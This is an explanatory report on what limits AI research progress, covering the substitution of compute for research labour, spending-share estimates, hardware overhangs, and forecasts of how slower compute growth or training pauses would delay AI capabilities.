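Greenblatt objected to the formula in the forum discussion. People in a world with a single slow researcher could use the same equation, with a ρ of −0.4, to conclude that billions of brilliant researchers would speed up progress only a few-fold. People in a world with modern AI companies but only an abacus could conclude the same about better computers. The result depends on whether one input is scarce at the start.

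He also pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the number of researchers by three or four. Suppose that the two mattered equally at the beginning and that ρ is −0.4. After growth of 10^8 in compute and 10^3.5 in labour, the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute would be:

10^(−3.2) / (10^(−3.2) + 10^(−1.4)) ≈ 0.016

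One per cent more compute would then raise research effort by less than 0.02%, and companies would have little reason to spend much of their research budgets on it, but they spend a great deal. Another participant replied that the relative price of compute had also fallen by orders of magnitude, so the change in quantities alone doesn't show that the inputs are substitutes. This is correct, but spending figures already include the change in price, so they are still evidence against a low ρ.

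Davidson accepted the objection to the simple formula, but thought it was weaker if the scarce input is frontier-sized trials. He roughly guessed that the number of these trials had changed little in a decade, while effective labour had grown about tenfold. If ρ is −0.4 and trials and labour were equally important at the start, the elasticity for trials would have risen from 0.5 to about 0.72. Trials would now be the scarcer input, but more labour would still help.

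Greenblatt's other example was a company with OpenAI's chips but much weaker staff, who think ten times more slowly. He expected it to progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. He argued that it would be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson considered this probably the strongest argument against a tight limit. Someone who believes in such a limit could reply that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, but Davidson doubted this because even slow researchers could use extra compute for automated search.

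The disagreement also raises the possibility that compute can replace labour better than labour can replace compute. Greenblatt suggested a model in which more compute always speeds up progress, while extra labour can multiply that speed only up to a maximum. This would support the hardware argument, but Greenblatt offered the model only as a possibility, without data to support it.

### Inferring elasticities from spending

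Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for ρ by considering only small changes. They use the standard economic result that, if a company minimises its costs, the elasticity of output with respect to an input equals that input's share of total spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $6 billion a year on compute and $3 billion on staff. If an extra dollar achieved more when spent on compute than on staff, the laboratory would move money to compute until the advantage disappeared. Increasing compute by 1% costs $60 million, twice as much as increasing staff by 1%, so it should also have twice the effect. The elasticities are then two thirds for compute and one third for staff.

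Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied this to OpenAI. They guessed that compute made up 59–75% of research spending and used 67% in their calculation. They estimated that compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. By these figures, compute supplied about three quarters of the growth in research effort, compared with two thirds in Greenblatt's division. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both depend heavily on guesses.

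The same share reduces what extra labour can do alone. If labour has an elasticity of one third, doubling it while compute stays fixed has only a third of the effect, on a logarithmic scale, of doubling both. Ho and Whitfill found that this brought all their central estimates of the *returns to research* below 1, meaning that doubling research labour would less than double A.

Spending shares reflect what a company's managers believe it needs, and they may be wrong. The shares also apply only to the present mix of inputs. With a ρ of −0.2 and equal elasticities at the start, a thousandfold increase in compute would lower compute's elasticity from 0.5 to 0.2, which cannot be inferred from a single year's accounts.

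Even the present shares are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues had figures for companies' total staff, but not for how many do research. They had estimates of the share of compute used for experiments, but not of total research spending. They also lacked a suitable price index, which matters because computing prices fall quickly while wages do not. The lack of data on inference compute (K) is also becoming more important. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI didn't give the current figure.

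### What the calibration leaves open

Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or more people. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that tripling research effort eventually triples A, which adds about seven points to the index. Progress would therefore keep accelerating on its own if each additional point raised research effort by more than about 15%.

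The actual gain seems to be smaller. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported came while the company's models gained 16 points, a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, though they expect the gain per point to be rising.

The calculation provides little evidence about the relative importance of compute and labour, because it assumes that researchers and experimental compute each tripled every year. Research effort then also triples, whatever weight each has. The calculation also treats a gain in people's productivity as a gain in the whole research effort. If labour has an elasticity of only a third, quadrupling its productivity raises research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

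Another of their formulas includes spending on inference directly:

gain in research effort per point = γ × inference's share of research spending

The parameter γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies of the current one. Older data suggest a value between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, inference would have to take about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget on inference would fall just short. Because these values of γ combine studies of different tasks and models, they cannot rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, but they show why the missing figure for inference spending matters so much.

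The calibration describes conditions at one moment. It can't be used to estimate how much further AI labour could grow before a shortage of experimental compute reduced its value, because that would require a value for ρ.

### Experiments that would vary compute and staff

An experiment could separate the effects of compute and research labour by changing one while holding the other fixed. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also proposed testing whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. If such algorithms usually did, compute would be less of a limit. A full test would need enough compute to train a leading model, which few organisations have. Whitfill and Wu also plan to run randomised trials to measure σ.

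Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest version is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey could help estimate present elasticities but not ρ, because ρ makes too small a difference for any manager to judge when compute only doubles. With 100 times as much compute, research effort would rise 10-fold if ρ is 0 and 3.9-fold if it is −0.4. An experiment on ρ should therefore use very large differences in compute, or small teams that can be given tiny budgets. If Jones is right about the long run, it should also last long enough for the teams to change how they work.

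Since these proposals were made, no laboratory appears to have published a trial that assigns compute and staff at random. The closest measurement is METR's comparison of people and agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, which counted the cost of both labour and experiments but assigned neither at random. Its trials are also very short, so the results may not apply to research on large models.

Researchers might avoid a study that could leave them with very little compute for months, and those who agreed might be the ones who needed it least. METR (2026) had a similar recruitment problem in a randomised trial of AI tools, when a growing number of software developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it struggled to measure the working time of people who ran several agents at once. It concluded that the data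 were an unreliable guide to the tools' effect.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With several years of these figures and price data, economists could repeat Whitfill and Wu's analysis without assuming how much compute went to research.

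## What the routes imply for the timing and speed of AI progress

Shulman and Sandberg examined the link between hardware and software because it affects forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive and how suddenly the world will change when it does. They concluded that the change would probably be gradual if human-level AI arrives early and abrupt if it arrives late.

### Early and gradual or late and abrupt

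Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* explains the conclusion with two cases. In the first, cheap hardware readily leads to better software, so human-level AI arrives early, on a machine near the limit of what its makers can afford. They have little computing power left to run more copies, so the AI's influence can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware.

If the link is weak, hardware keeps improving for years after it has become powerful enough, while researchers still lack the necessary insights. When someone finds them, there is a *hardware overhang*, a stock of computing power much larger than the new program needs to run. The research group AI Impacts points out in *Hardware overhang* that this hardware need not be idle, because its owners can divert it from other uses. They could run many copies of the program at once, or run it faster. Salamon (2011) stressed running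 it faster, because a biological brain works at a fixed speed while software speeds up with its hardware.

The size of the overhang depends on the delay and on how fast computing grows. Suppose the industry has just enough hardware to run one human-level AI, but the software comes later:

| Delay | Capacity if total computing grows 2.5-fold a year | Capacity if only computing per dollar grows, by 1.4-fold a year |
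|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 times what is needed | 2 times |
| 5 years | 98 times | 5 times |
| 10 years | About 9,500 times | 29 times |

Only the first column assumes that spending on chips keeps growing. In 2010, AI was a minor use of computing, and hardware would have kept improving whether or not AI succeeded. Today companies buy AI chips because they expect to make money from AI. If the software disappointed them for ten years, they would probably buy far fewer, and the overhang would be closer to 29-fold than to 9,500-fold.

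Sandberg considered a late, abrupt change more dangerous because years of poor results would leave most societies unprepared. He also found it hard to argue consistently that AI would come late but change the world gradually. That could happen, though, if human-level AI needs far more computing than a human brain seems to use. Hardware would then cause the delay, and the first system would still run near the limit of what its makers could afford.

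### Training takes more computing than running

AI development since 2010 looks more like the early case, because companies have spent about as much on computing as they could raise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

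But running one copy of a model takes far less computing than training it. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* gives typical figures of tens of thousands of chips for training and a few dozen for each running copy. If a company trains a model on 50,000 chips and each copy needs 50, it can run 1,000 copies as soon as training ends. The number of agents can be much higher, because one copy can usually serve many users at once. By the earlier estimate, the 6,144 chips that trained Beam could run about 59,000 agents.

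The gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it widens as models grow. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* gives a rule of thumb that running a model once takes roughly the square root of the compute used to train it. A hundredfold increase in training compute then makes each run take only ten times as much compute, so the larger set of chips used for training can run ten times as many copies.

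Sandberg expected the makers of the first human-level AI to be limited by the computing needed to run it, but companies are now limited by the computing needed to train a model. An early arrival therefore no longer implies little spare hardware. Even if cheap hardware readily leads to software, and human-level AI arrives early as a result, the chips used to train it could run thousands of copies almost immediately. After that, the supply of chips would again limit how fast the number of copies could grow, except where better software let each copy use less computing.

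Heavy use of inference compute (K) partly restores the old premise. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if a model performs well only with a lot of computing per request, its owner can run fewer copies, and the first human-level systems will cost more. If each of the 59,000 agents needed 1,000 times as much computing to do useful work, the same chips could run only 59.

Companies also already use their chips to run slightly weaker models, so replacing one model with the next changes only as much as the two models differ. For example, a thousand copies of a model that does 55% of a job may do little more than a thousand copies of one that does 50%. But the change would be abrupt if a new model could suddenly do the whole job.

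Some people worried about dangerous AI have argued for developing AI quickly, so that the best models would always use much of the world's computing and no large overhang could build up. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such AI safe. The argument is also weaker because running a trained model takes little computing, so fast development doesn't use up the hardware that could run copies.

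### Why computing may grow more slowly

If growth in computing speeds up AI progress, a slowdown in that growth should delay it. Leading companies have expanded partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can't grow much faster than the world total.

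The industry would struggle to keep up that pace. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending must rise about 2.9-fold a year for computing to grow fourfold. At that rate, annual spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $23 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of today's world economy.

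Construction also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company investing less than $30 million can rent chips almost immediately. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. For a $300 billion investment, the industry may have to build new chip factories, which takes four to five years.

Revenue from better AI could pay for some of this growth. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI earns more money, which buys more training compute and leads to still more capable AI. This loop accelerates by itself only if ten times as much training compute raises income more than tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback through the wider economy to be slower than feedback through better algorithms.

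A slowdown would not stop progress at once. Even with constant spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, and each new generation would be better than the last.

### A forecast with slower growth in computing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much such a slowdown would delay AI. They measured progress by METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes humans. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

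Their model has two equations, with T for training compute and E for experimental compute:

time horizon = F(A × T)

growth of A per year = E^λ × A^(1−β), up to a constant

The second is the standard innovation formula with experimental compute in place of labour. When E grows at a steady rate, the percentage growth of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If E and T also grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute:

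growth rate of horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here e is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. If the logarithm of compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon.

This holds only if e stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this assumption on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. The models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. The horizon rose with compute at similar rates in both families. After each combination of family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. However, most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

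For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They compared the resulting dates with an extension of the past trend:

| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 2 years |
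| 1 month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| 1 month | 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. When Whitfill and colleagues let e fall as compute grows, the delay for the one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

The forecast assumes that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress and labour does not. This rules out an acceleration in which AI systems doing research improve software without more hardware. The test on Llama and Qwen can't support the assumption, because it measured only the direct effect of training compute. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference as long as their number kept growing at the recent rate, by a factor of 1.6 a year. With them included, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

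### Whether algorithms depend on computing or on time

A slowdown in computing has a direct effect, because training runs grow more slowly, and an indirect one, because researchers may find fewer improvements. The two can be separated with Whitfill and colleagues' estimates of 0.454 for e and 3.5-fold a year for algorithmic progress (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 37). If training compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon's growth rate is:

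0.454 × (ln 4 + ln 3.5) ≈ 1.2 per year

This gives a doubling time of about seven months, the same as the historical trend. The next table shows the doubling time if compute growth slows, under three assumptions about what drives algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress depends on | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 2-fold a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 7 months | 9 months | 15 months |
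| Half on time, half on compute | 7 months | 11 months | 29 months |
| Compute only | 7 months | 14 months | Growth fades towards zero |

Past data again fit all three assumptions. If compute stops growing, the direct effect alone cuts the speed of progress by about half. If half of algorithmic progress also depends on compute, progress slows to about a quarter of its former speed. If that share is two thirds, in line with Greenblatt's estimate, or three quarters, in line with Ho and Whitfill's, the horizon would double only every three and a half to five years.

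These are long-run rates, and the indirect effect takes time to appear because researchers can still run as many experiments as before. In the compute-only case with β = 1, algorithmic efficiency would still improve 2.3-fold in the first year after a halt, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.2-fold in the fifth. But the gains from scale-dependent improvements would stop growing immediately. AI agents could offset part of the loss if they took over more research.

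When Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* in December 2026, Anthropic had just postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks while continuing its other research. He reported that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true delay would be slightly longer. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use them in the delayed run.

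Lifland also estimated the effect of waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research. If the waits began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. By these estimates, withholding new models from AI research causes a much longer delay than postponing one training run, but the comparison is uneven because the waiting period applies repeatedly while the training delay happens once.

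### Catching up after a slowdown

What happens after a slowdown depends on its cause. If companies slow down because they can't get enough chips, they have no unused stock to help them catch up later. If a rule limits the size of training runs while the industry keeps making chips, companies could use the accumulated capacity as soon as the rule ended. Some people also call this an overhang, although it concerns training a larger model rather than running an existing one. In the discussion *Taboo compute overhang*, one participant proposed defining the term by how quickly the largest training runs could grow.

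If such a rule lasts five years and total computing grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest training run could then become about 98 times as large. With an elasticity of 0.454, this would lengthen the time horizon about eightfold, equal to 21 months of progress at the old rate.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that rapid progress would follow only if the rule ended suddenly or companies evaded it, and if companies could then largely catch up to where they would have been without it. Companies that had also cut their experiments would still have to make the discoveries they had missed, some of which require one trial after another. The rule's makers could spread the increase over several years by ending the rule in stages.
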